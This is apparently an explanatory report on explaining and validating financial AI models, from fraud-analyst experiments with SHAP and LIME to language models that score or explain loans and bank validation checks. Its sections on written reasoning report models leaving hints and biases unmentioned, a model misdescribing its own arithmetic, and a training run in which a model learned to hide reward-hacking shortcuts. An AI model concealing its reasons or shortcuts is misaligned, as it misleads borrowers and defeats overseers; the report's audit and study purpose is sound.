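Professionals know more about their cases than people recruited online, and researchers can check fraud decisions against what later happened. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) reports an experiment in which three fraud analysts reviewed online purchases that were hard for a retailer's model to classify. With only the transaction data, they were right 62% of the time. When they also saw the model's score, accuracy fell to 51%. Adding an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree-based models, raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%, but none of the three differed significantly from the score alone.

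Those results looked promising for explanations, but half of the purchases in the experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the analysts' actual work. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) ran a new version with the same three analysts. They used the actual fraud rate and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They estimated the share of possible revenue that the retailer would lose through wrong decisions, rather than relying on accuracy, and counted a missed fraud as more costly than a wrongly blocked customer.

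The experiment also included two kinds of fake explanation. One listed inputs picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an internet address. Analysts reviewed 500 transactions in each condition.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time per case | Decisions they felt sure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 12% |
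| Data and model score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 24% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 27% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 33% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 36% |
| Data, score and random inputs | 9.0% | 56 seconds | About the same as with the score |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 seconds | About the same as with the score |

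The score saved the analysts time, but adding explanations used up some of that time. No explanation significantly changed the revenue lost. The analysts' decisions were no better with real explanations than with fake ones, although they rated the information much lower when the explanation was fake. They felt more confident with explanations but passed about as many cases to a senior colleague as they did without them.

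The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. At a fraud rate of 15%, each condition contained about 75 frauds. Analysts caught roughly 37 of them with the score alone and about 30 with real explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also ran the conditions one after another, testing SHAP first among the explanations and the fake ones last, so practice may explain some of the differences in speed.

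A larger experiment in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) supports the main result. Its 37 participants, many of whom knew machine learning and Shapley values well, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases included card payments, loans and home-equity credit lines. Reviewers saw the model's score, either alone or with an explanation from one of eight versions of SHAP, then decided whether the case was a risk.

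No version of the explanations significantly improved reviewers' accuracy, including the one they most often called clear, which fills in each missing input independently of the others. Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% to 60%. One of these was the observational version, which can credit a correlated input that the model never uses. Reviewers were much less likely to be right when the model's score was far from the truth, so the explanations did little to protect them from its mistakes.

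Oliveira e Silva and colleagues then checked whether standard software measures, including one for faithfulness, predicted people's reactions. Better scores were not associated with greater clarity or confidence, and explanations that concentrated on fewer inputs were associated with less confidence. A bank therefore can't infer from a good software score that its analysts will find an explanation clear, let alone make better decisions with it.

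### Bank staff who oversee a biased model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a model that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers recruited 1,411 banking and human resources staff in Italy and Germany. The banking staff chose whom to lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier received a sum of money, seen it triple and decided how much to repay. Each lender earned what one of the chosen applicants had repaid. Human resources staff made similar choices about whom to hire for an arithmetic task.

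One group decided without advice. A second group received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Both models came with LIME-based explanations that marked each of an applicant's characteristics with pluses or minuses. The researchers told the third group that relying on its model could lead them to discriminate.

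Participants followed neither model closely. Even when the model rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The advice still influenced them. Without a model, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led them to favour men and also led to discrimination against Italians.

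The design doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because everyone who received advice also received an explanation. It does show that a penalty for being a woman still affected decisions when it was openly displayed with a warning. Some participants may have seen the penalty but not considered it an error. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

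### Counterfactuals and other formats that helped

Counterfactual explanations have produced some of the better results. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications. Participants had no AI help, an AI recommendation alone, or an AI recommendation with one of four kinds of explanation: similar cases, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals. Counterfactuals improved accuracy compared with the other conditions, while feature attributions did not. Participants nevertheless found counterfactuals harder to understand.

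Counterfactuals helped mainly when the AI was right. In those cases, they led people to follow its recommendations more often and with less mental effort, which is useful but different from catching errors.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, gave 306 people a loan-approval task with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out changes to an application. Some participants used a dashboard and others asked questions in a chat. The chat produced somewhat better understanding and more trust, but both groups over-relied on the AI even with several kinds of explanation available. Over-reliance was worse when a language model ran the chat. The researchers suspect that exploring a model this way leads people to believe they understand it more deeply than they do.

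Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues got better results by changing the task. In one of their later experiments, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model. Those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than people in the earlier experiments had. In another, a note pointed out that certain apartments had unusual layouts, and people who saw the weights did almost as well as those who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had given people too much to look at, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms.

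A bank could ask loan officers to record their own view before they see the model's advice, and could flag applications that differ from those the model learned from. But deciding first is not a reliable safeguard, because participants in He and colleagues' experiment did so and still over-relied on the AI's advice. Flags only catch problems that the bank has thought to look for.

The analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment wanted to know how the highlighted facts compared with their organisation's past decisions and whether the information was accurate. The experiment had added the explanation to a page that was already full. The analysts wanted the software to use the explanation to rearrange the page instead, so that they wouldn't have to scan the whole transaction.

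### From a short task to daily work

Most of these participants spent a short time on imaginary cases, while a fraud analyst may use the same tool for years. Over that time, analysts might learn where a model tends to fail, or they might stop reading its explanations. In the experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts seemed to get better at ignoring explanations as the experiment went on. In the 2026 experiment, people became faster as they reviewed more cases, but not significantly more accurate. Experimenters writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people did not learn to disregard poor advice from an algorithm, even when they received an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

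Some errors are probably easier to catch in short experimental tasks than at work. In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, three out of five decisions were wrong, and the researchers had warned participants that the algorithm could make errors. A loan officer who sees one faulty refusal in several hundred has much less reason to look closely. But a loan officer can also phone the applicant, ask a colleague or request another document, and most experiments allow none of these.

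The evidence on trained staff is also limited. The two earlier fraud experiments used the same three analysts, and only five of the 37 people in the 2026 experiment were professional fraud analysts. The Joint Research Centre recruited many more professionals, but they played a repayment game instead of assessing real loans.

Feedback may matter more than the length of the task. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the model's, had been right. Lending has a similar problem, because an officer who approves a bad loan on the model's advice may find out only when the borrower stops paying, months or years later.

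## Language models that make or explain financial decisions

Staff who struggle with SHAP charts may find a paragraph from a language model easier to read, but whether the paragraph is true depends on what information the language model was given. A bank can give the language model a scoring model's SHAP values to put into words. It can give the language model only the applicant's file and score, and ask what produced the score. Or it can have the language model assess the application and write its reasons, perhaps as an agent that gathers documents over several steps. The US guidance of April 2026 does not cover generative AI, so American banks have to choose their own tests for all these uses.

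### Putting SHAP values into words

Evite and colleagues say that financial institutions are experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values, rules and policies into text for relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers. They warn that the text may be plausible without being faithful to the scoring model.

A language model's explanation can be wrong even if the SHAP values are correct. A model writing a helpful letter could easily add that paying down a card would improve the applicant's chances. In the earlier example of two lenders with the same attribution for card use, this would be true at only one of the lenders.

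In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models preserve a list of reasons. Using 39,239 Lending Club loans with 24 inputs each, they trained a logistic regression and boosted trees to predict default. For 500 loans, they ranked the inputs by their contribution to each model's prediction, then told GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to reproduce each ranking. The only mistake in the 3,000 answers was that Claude changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months".

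The near-perfect score measures only copying, because the prompt included no values or directions of effect and forbade any explanation. The test therefore could not show whether the language models would reverse an effect or invent a cause. A test closer to actual use would have them write a complete letter and check every statement against the SHAP values. Geng and colleagues also suggest shuffling the rankings or adding decoy inputs, which would show whether a language model follows the list or overrides it with general ideas about credit. A lender that only needs to name four factors can avoid the risk of such errors by keeping a fixed phrase for each factor.

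### Explaining a score without access to the model

In a harder task, Geng and colleagues withheld the rankings. The language models received the borrower's data, the predicted probability of default and the type of scoring model, and had to name the four inputs that had contributed most. In one version, they were also given two other borrowers' cases with the correct answers.

| Scoring model | Language model | Correct inputs among the four, no examples | With two examples |
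|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% |
| Logistic regression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% |
| Logistic regression | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% |
| Boosted trees | GPT-4-turbo | 21% | 38% |
| Boosted trees | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 32% |
| Boosted trees | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would score 17% on average. Without examples, the best results were only slightly better than guessing, and half were clearly worse. Even with examples, GPT-4-turbo named all four inputs correctly for 3 of the 500 borrowers when explaining the boosted trees.

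The researchers also asked the language models to rank all 24 inputs. Gemini often returned only one or two. For the other two language models, the researchers compared the rankings with the reference using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. τ never exceeded 0.40 for the logistic regression or 0.27 for the boosted trees.

Scores below chance suggest that the language models judged the importance of inputs differently from the method behind the reference rankings. For the logistic regression, Geng and colleagues multiplied each weight by the borrower's value for that input. This compares the borrower with someone whose inputs are all zero, including their credit score, unless the inputs had first been rescaled. A loan officer wouldn't make that comparison, and a language model that draws on general lending knowledge probably wouldn't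 either. The two examples may have helped partly by showing how the reference rankings were calculated.

The scoring also treated overlapping inputs as different answers. Loan grade, sub-grade and interest rate carry much the same information, but a model that gave the interest rate got no credit if the reference gave the sub-grade. The percentages therefore understate how often the language models gave the right kind of reason.

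The main problem is that the language model never had access to the scoring model, and more generous scoring would not solve it. If two lenders' boosted trees gave a borrower the same score for different reasons, the language model would receive identical prompts and have no basis for giving different explanations. A bank could let the language model run the scoring model on altered applications. The language model's statements about what would change the score would then rest on results that a validator can reproduce.

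### Language models as credit scorers

Researchers can run SHAP on a language model that does the scoring and compare the results with the model's own explanation. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues did this in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) with three small open models, which estimated the probability of repayment from 21 facts about each Lending Club loan. The models' explanations often disagreed with SHAP. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) reports a similar result across several financial datasets. On average, the models correctly stated the direction of an input's effect only a little more than half the time, and they made many mistakes even on the three most important inputs.

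The disagreement doesn't establish which explanation was wrong. AlMarri and colleagues asked for a brief explanation of each estimate, but they asked about the direction of an input's effect only in general, for example whether annual income would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. A sensible general answer may not match how the model treated one borrower's income. Their SHAP values were also rough, because they averaged over four random orders of the inputs and used five artificial average borrowers as the reference. Using this kind of summary changed the leading factors in Hwang and colleagues' tests. A more conclusive test would be to change a borrower's income, run the language model again and see whether the estimate moved in the direction the model had given.

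Cost explains the rough SHAP values. The number of runs for one loan is approximately

orders × (inputs + 1) × reference cases = 4 × 22 × 5 = 440

or 110,000 runs for the 250 loans in the study. Each run requires a response from a language model, which is far slower than adding up the outputs of a few hundred small trees.

### Free text and tasks with several steps

SHAP and LIME work best on a form with a fixed set of fields, but a loan file made up of emails, payslips and a business plan has no such fields. Treating every word as an input takes a lot of computation. With the same settings, a 3,000-word file would need about 60,000 runs.

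Leaving a word out also has no clear meaning. SHAP can replace a missing income figure with the incomes of other applicants, but the word "not" has no comparable substitute. Deleting it from "has not missed a payment" reverses the meaning of the sentence. Deleting words at random produces text that no applicant would write, and the language model's response to it may reveal little about how the model treats real files. Analysts can avoid some of these problems by removing or rewriting whole facts, such as every reference to a past bankruptcy, but the explanation then depends on how they divided the file into facts.

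Both methods also need a number to explain. If a language model answers only "approve" or "refuse", an analyst can use the probability of "approve", provided the supplier discloses it. A five-page credit memo has no such number, so the analyst has to choose one, such as the recommended loan amount, and the attributions will not cover the rest of the memo. Random variation between runs also makes attribution harder.

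An agent creates some of its own inputs. Suppose it misreads a monthly income of £3,800 on a payslip as £1,800. It calculates that loan repayments of £810 would take 45% of the applicant's income, when the true figure is 21%, and recommends refusal. SHAP applied to the last step would correctly identify the high ratio as the reason for the recommendation, but the error occurred two steps earlier, when the agent read the payslip.

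The analyst can usually learn more by correcting the result of one step and rerunning only the steps after it than by changing the original file and running the whole agent again. After even a small change to the file, the agent might open different documents or use a different calculator, so the two runs may have few steps in common. In the payslip example, entering £3,800 by hand and rerunning the later steps would show whether the misreading caused the refusal. Correcting a single step requires a record of every step, which banks' agents do not always keep.

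Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Singapore's monetary authority has observed a general lack of established methods for explaining the outputs of generative AI. Many users therefore turn to the explanation that is easiest to obtain, the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before its answer.

### Whether written reasoning names the cause

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by editing the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes. If a model gives the same answer after researchers delete half its reasoning, the answer probably did not depend on the deleted half. How much the answer depends on the reasoning varies by task and model.

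Another test adds something to the question that could influence the answer, then checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it didn't mention the hint, so a bank shouldn't treat detailed reasoning as more trustworthy.

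Models trained to reason at length may still be more faithful than ordinary language models. An earlier study, summarised in *Lie to Me*, found that three such models were substantially more faithful, but it used only one kind of hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The text compresses a very large calculation, so it can omit one influence and still include steps that the answer depended on. This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning worthless, but it helps lenders less, because US rules don't allow a refusal letter to omit a principal reason, even if the reasons it gives are true.

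### Unmentioned influences on loan decisions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such omissions in 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A language model read a small sample of applications and proposed attributes that might affect decisions, such as religion or writing style. For each attribute, it produced two versions of an application meant to differ only in that attribute. Seven language models acted as loan officers and wrote out their reasoning.

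If n₁ applications succeed only in the first version, n₂ succeed only in the second, and N is the total number of pairs, the difference in approval rates is

(n₁ − n₂) / N

The researchers used McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different decisions. If an attribute has no effect, about half of these pairs should differ in each direction. They classified an influence as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it as a justification in no more than 30% of these pairs.

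| Attribute that raised the approval rate | Models with an unmentioned effect | Size of effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Better English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| More formal writing | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Belonging to an ethnic minority | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Belonging to a religious minority | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 refused one version of an application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about religion. Its reasoning for the refusal treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while its reasoning for the approval gave more weight to the applicant's good credit record. Neither response cited religion. Someone who read only the refusal would have found the reason convincing, since the debt was real and relevant.

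However, a single pair like this can't show whether religion decided the applicant's case, because decisions often changed in both directions. The paper's figures for religion imply that the decision changed in roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs, with about 220 changes favouring the minority religion and 130 favouring the majority one. That difference is too large to be chance, so religion did affect decisions overall.

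Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by instructing a model to favour or penalise certain attributes. The method found 34 of 40 secret preferences and always identified their direction. It also correctly set aside all 40 preferences that the model had been told to state openly. This is good evidence that the method can find a strong preference once somebody has proposed the right attribute, but it does not test for preferences that nobody has proposed.

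The method can also miss misleading reasoning, because it counts an attribute as mentioned even if the model dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, described demographic facts as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the attribute affected the decision anyway, that statement would be worse than not mentioning it, because it would falsely reassure the reader.

The applications were synthetic, the seven models are no longer the newest, and some pairs may have differed in more than the intended attribute, so a lender can't use the percentages as estimates for its own system. It can run the same test on its own applications, which requires only the ability to submit them to the system. It would also have to decide which influences are improper. A preference for women is sex discrimination. Favoring clear writing might be acceptable when assessing a business plan, but it could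 disadvantage immigrants on a consumer loan form.

### Training that hides the reasons

If a bank found ethnicity in a model's reasoning, training the model not to mention it could go wrong, as an accident at Google suggests. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts here are ways to score highly in training without doing the task properly.

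Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose figures Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, states that language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common.

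In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small and was not part of any model that Google released, so the percentages may not carry over to other models. But the same mechanism would apply at a bank, where penalising the word "ethnicity" would reward a model for omitting it, whether or not ethnicity still affected its decisions. The bank could detect this by comparing approval rates on paired applications before and after training.

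Models may also do less of their reasoning in writing, which would leave less of it for a reader to inspect. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence.

### Examining a model's internals

Some researchers bypass the text and study the numbers inside the network. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from h, such as whether the applicant is a woman. A linear probe calculates

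w · h + b

and predicts "woman" if the result is above zero. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible values of h.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers remove the part of h that lies along w, let the model finish its calculation and see whether the loan decision changes. If h is (3, 4) and the probe uses only the first number, for example, the edit leaves (0, 4). If the approval gap between men and women disappears after the edit, the model was probably using that information. Researchers should also make a change of similar size along a random direction, because any large enough disturbance can change a decision.

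With a probe, researchers must decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring patterns without being told what they are. It rewrites h as an approximate sum

h ≈ c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

where each d is a learned direction, or feature, and each a measures how active that feature is. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the total activity, so only a few of the many thousands of features are active at once. Researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "missed payments".

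The label is a guess until someone changes the feature and observes the result. In 2024, Anthropic researchers greatly increased the activity of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The equivalent test for a "missed payments" feature would be to turn it off and check whether the model treats the applicant as if the payments had been on time. The approximation also leaves out part of h, so an influence may be missing from the list of features.

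An attribution graph traces how features in earlier layers of a model contribute to later ones and to an output. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became "Sacramento". In the same study, the model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done so, it falsely said it had used the standard school method of carrying the 1.

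These graphs are difficult to produce and read. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, even though most were far shorter than a loan file. A graph also describes a simplified replacement for the model, so they had to confirm its main links by changing the original model.

### Tests of these tools on financial tasks

Few researchers have used these tools on financial tasks. Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024) asked GPT-2 Small, a very small model from 2019, to identify possible violations of fair-lending law. They copied internal values from one prompt into the calculation for another and found a few components that strongly affected the answer. Current models are much larger, so a similar search would be far harder.

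In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025), Chen, Didisheim and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to relate a model's economic forecasts to concepts such as sentiment and technical analysis. By changing features, they could make the model more optimistic or more risk-averse. The features therefore influenced the forecasts, but the paper doesn't show that a bank could use them to list the main reasons for refusing one borrower.

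The result closest to a lending decision comes from hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), cited by Arcuschin and colleagues, found that a model's internal representations of race and gender caused differences in which candidates it would interview. Removing the directions that encode race and gender usually reduced the gap to less than one percentage point. A bank could try the same method on loan applications, then check whether the model still infers race and gender from names, employers or districts.

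All of these tools require access to h, and the most convincing tests also require changing it. A bank that rents a closed model can usually do neither, because it only sends text to the supplier and gets text back. The supplier may also show only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the bank can't examine the full text. Publishing the weights would reveal the supplier's most valuable asset, but the supplier could run agreed tests itself and report the results. The bank would then have to trust the supplier's choice of tests, and repeat them whenever the supplier changed the model.

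A bank can use all three tools on its own computers if it has an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a model's future behaviour and limits are still hard to assess even when its weights are open. The bank also needs specialists to interpret the tools' results, whereas it can run a paired test of loan applications with little more than a spreadsheet.

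### Whether a language model is easier to question

Language models appear to have an advantage over scoring models because a validator can ask them in ordinary words why they refused a loan, whether a different job would have mattered and which part of the file was unclear. With boosted trees, the validator has to turn every question into a change of inputs. A language model can also respond to an unusual circumstance, such as a career break, that a scoring model has no field for.

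That flexibility also gives the validator more to check. A scoring model with 24 inputs can respond only to those inputs, although some may stand in for other facts, while a language model can respond to anything in the file, including its tone, spelling or the order of the documents. The conversation may suggest what to test, but the evidence so far gives little reason to accept the answers without running the model again. Arcuschin and colleagues cite research by Mayne and colleagues (2025) in which language models could not reliably state the smallest change that would alter their own decisions, proposing changes that were either larger than necessary or too small to work. A conversation run by a language model can also make over-reliance worse, as He and colleagues found.

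A fair test would give a language model and boosted trees the same loan applications and plant the same fault in both, such as a penalty for applicants from one branch. Validators who don't know about the fault would get equal time to find it. Some would question the language model, some would only run altered applications through it, and others would use SHAP and altered applications on the trees. The researchers could compare how often each group found the fault and how often it reported one that wasn't there, and could also ask the validators to predict each model's decisions on new applications. If questioning the language model is an advantage, validators who question it should do better than those who only run altered applications through it, and at least as well as those who test the trees.

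## How firms and supervisors check models they only partly understand

Banks use many models that their own staff can't fully explain, and most checks on those models don't depend on explanations. A validator can compare a model's predictions with later defaults, change its inputs to see how the predictions change, or run a simpler model on the same applicants. These checks catch many faults, but some faults can pass all of them for a year or more.

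### What firms report about their own understanding

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of the 118 UK financial firms that responded said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and about a third said they understood them completely. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues link the partial understanding to third-party models. In the regulators' newer survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a constraint on adoption. This lower figure doesn't show that understanding has improved since 2024, because a firm can understand a product poorly without regarding that as a constraint.

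The 2024 answers are hard to interpret. A bank that understands its credit model thoroughly but knows little about a chatbot it bought would probably report partial understanding. "Understanding" could mean that someone has read the supplier's documents, or that staff can predict what the model will do. The firms were also answering their own supervisors, which gave them a reason to sound competent.

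The Institute of International Finance, a trade group, and the consultancy EY jointly survey firms. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report the survey's main finding on explainability differently in two places, first as the top issue that firms raise with regulators about AI, and then as the top issue that the two sides discuss. Firms that raise it may want clearer or looser rules, while supervisors who raise it may be dissatisfied with firms' answers. Under either description, the finding doesn't measure how well anyone understands a model.

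The European Banking Authority's 2023 report on machine learning in capital models draws on a consultation in which banks listed counterfactual explanations among their methods. The respondents chose to take part and often had an interest in the outcome. Their answers show which tools some banks use, but not whether the tools give correct explanations.

Supervisors learn more when they examine the systems themselves. The Swiss supervisor FINMA found AI results that people could not understand, explain or reproduce, and so could not critically assess. It looked more closely at explainability where a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. It asked what drove an application's results and how the application behaved under different conditions. Singapore's monetary authority reported in 2024 that, for some newer uses of generative AI, banks may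 have no known correct answers to test it against. These reviews identify real problems but don't show how common they are across the industry.

A bank could run a counterfactual simulation test, in which its validators predict a model's outputs for 50 altered applications, and publish the share they predicted correctly. That result would have a clear meaning, unlike a claim of "complete understanding", but banks would need to use equally difficult cases for their scores to be comparable.

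### Reading the design of a credit model

Suppose a bank is validating a gradient-boosted tree model that estimates the risk that a borrower will default on a $10,000 personal loan, defined as falling 90 days behind within a year. The model has 500 trees and 600 inputs, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 12%.

The validator starts with conceptual soundness, reading the documents that describe which past loans the developers used, how they defined default and what each input means. The validator might notice that the training data contain no loans to self-employed people, or that the developers counted borrowers who repaid early as defaulters.

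A fault in the inputs is easier to miss. Suppose one of the 600 input fields is an "account status code" that collections staff overwrite when a borrower falls behind. The validator can't tell this from the name. If finding out when staff fill in a field takes 20 minutes, checking all 600 takes 200 hours. A reliable ranking of the inputs by importance would probably put the status code near the top, so the validator could check it on the first morning. Permutation importance should be good enough for this. It would help much less if the same information had leaked into thirty fields, each with a small effect.

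### Waiting for borrowers to default

Outcomes analysis would eventually expose the status code, because the model would do worse on new applicants, whose code is always blank.

Suppose the bank makes 1,000 loans a month, and the model predicts that 4% of the borrowers will default when the true figure is 5%. The bank has complete results for the first month's loans only after another 12 months, when it has made 12,000 more loans with the same model. Those results are weak evidence of the error, because the bank sees about 50 defaults instead of the predicted 40, and chance alone typically moves the number by about six. Four months of loans would give convincing evidence, with about 200 defaults instead of 160 and a typical chance variation of about 12, but the bank would have to wait 16 months for the complete results.

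Banks can look at missed first payments much sooner, but these are a different outcome, and some happen only because a customer entered the wrong account number.

A correct average can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the model predicts a 4% default risk for 9,000 customers who apply at branches and for 1,000 who come from a price-comparison website. The true rates are 3.5% for the branch customers and 8.5% for the website customers. The bank expects 400 defaults and gets 400, 315 from branches and 85 from the website. Splitting the results by channel would reveal the errors, but someone has to think of doing it. An explanation could help if it showed that the model ignored the channel or treated it in a way that made no sense.

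Outcomes analysis leaves out refused applicants. Suppose the model gives a group of 5,000 refused applicants an average default risk of 20% when their true risk is 6%. The bank turns away good customers, but its outcomes analysis doesn't show the error because none of them received a loan. Retraining the model on approved loans doesn't correct the error.

The bank could lend to a random sample of the group. Out of 200 test loans, about 40 would default if the model were right and about 12 if the true risk were 6%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. At the earlier figure of $6,000 lost per default, the test would cost about $240,000 if the model were right, less the interest from borrowers who repaid. Credit bureau records are cheaper and show whether refused applicants repaid other lenders. But they leave out anyone who was refused everywhere, and the other loans may have had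 different terms. A reliable explanation could help the bank choose which refused applicants to test, for example if it showed that an implausible factor had driven their refusals.

### Comparing the trees with a simpler model

To benchmark the model, the validator runs a logistic regression on the same 10,000 applicants. Each model refuses 2,000 of them, and the two agree on 9,400 decisions. This 94% agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because two unrelated models that each refused a fifth of applicants would agree on 68% of decisions by chance.

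The 600 disagreements are the most useful result. The trees approve 300 people whom the regression refuses, and later defaults will show whether approving them was wise. The trees also refuse 300 people whom the regression approves, and the bank won't learn how this group repays unless it lends to some of them. A reliable explanation would make it easier for the validator to tell whether the trees have found a real interaction, such as high debt being more dangerous on a new account, or have fitted a chance pattern in the data, because the validator could then look for similar borrowers among past loans.

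Benchmarking one model against another does not reveal faults that both share. If both learned from the account status code, they may agree closely and both be wrong.

### Changing the inputs and retraining the model

In a sensitivity test, the validator changes one input and runs the model again. The test could show that the estimated risk falls from 22% to 14% when an applicant's card use rises above 95% of the limit, perhaps because only a few such borrowers appeared in the training data and most of them happened to repay.

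A test that shows no change in a model's scores can be misleading. Suppose a tree-based model takes the central bank's interest rate as an input, and the rate never exceeded 5% in the training data. Every threshold the trees apply to the rate is then below 5%, so raising it from 5% to 10% doesn't change any scores. A validator might mistake this for resilience, but the model can't distinguish the two rates. A list of the trees' thresholds would reveal the problem, though attributions would not.

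Faults that involve several inputs are harder to find. The 600 inputs form 179,700 pairs. A computer can test them all, but a validator can't read a chart for each one. A reliable ranking of the strongest interactions would let the validator start with the top twenty.

A bank can test a model's stability by retraining it with different random numbers and counting the decisions that change. If decisions change for 3% of 10,000 applicants, those 300 people were approved or refused partly by luck. A stable model may still be wrong, because retraining on the same flawed records can reproduce the same fault every time.

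### Comparing groups

A bank can test a model for fairness without an explanation of how it works. If the model approves 75% of applicants from one ethnic group and 60% from another, the bank can calculate the 15-percentage-point gap from the decisions and each applicant's known or estimated ethnicity.

The cause of the gap is less clear. It could be differences in income, postcodes that stand in for ethnicity, or past decisions that left one group with shorter credit histories. The validator can replace the postcodes, run the model again and measure the gap. If the gap hardly changes, the model may not depend much on postcode, or other inputs may carry the same information. A reliable explanation could suggest which inputs to examine, though in FinRegLab's evaluation removing such inputs did little to improve fairness.

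The test also covers only the groups that someone chose to compare. Approval rates might match between men and women, and between younger and older people, while the rate for older women is low. In a subgroup of 60 applicants, even a gap of 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

### Monitoring after launch

Because defaults arrive slowly, banks also monitor whether new applicants resemble those in the training data. A common measure, the population stability index, is

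Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

where e is the share of applicants in a score band when the bank built the model and a is the share now. Many lenders investigate if the index exceeds 0.1 and consider rebuilding the model above 0.25.

Suppose a new web form records some applicants' monthly income in the field for annual income. The share of applicants in the riskiest band rises from 20% to 30%, while the middle band falls from 60% to 55% and the safest from 20% to 15%. The population stability index is 0.059, so it triggers no investigation, even though the share in the riskiest band has grown by half.

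Calculating an index for the income field itself could catch the error within days. But a bank that monitors 600 fields will get frequent alarms, many of them about fields that barely affect the score. A reliable explanation would help staff decide which alarms to investigate first.

No index of this kind detects a change in how borrowers behave. If a large employer closes, applicants may submit the same incomes and credit histories as before but default more often. The bank then has to wait for missed payments or learn of the closure from a source other than its model.

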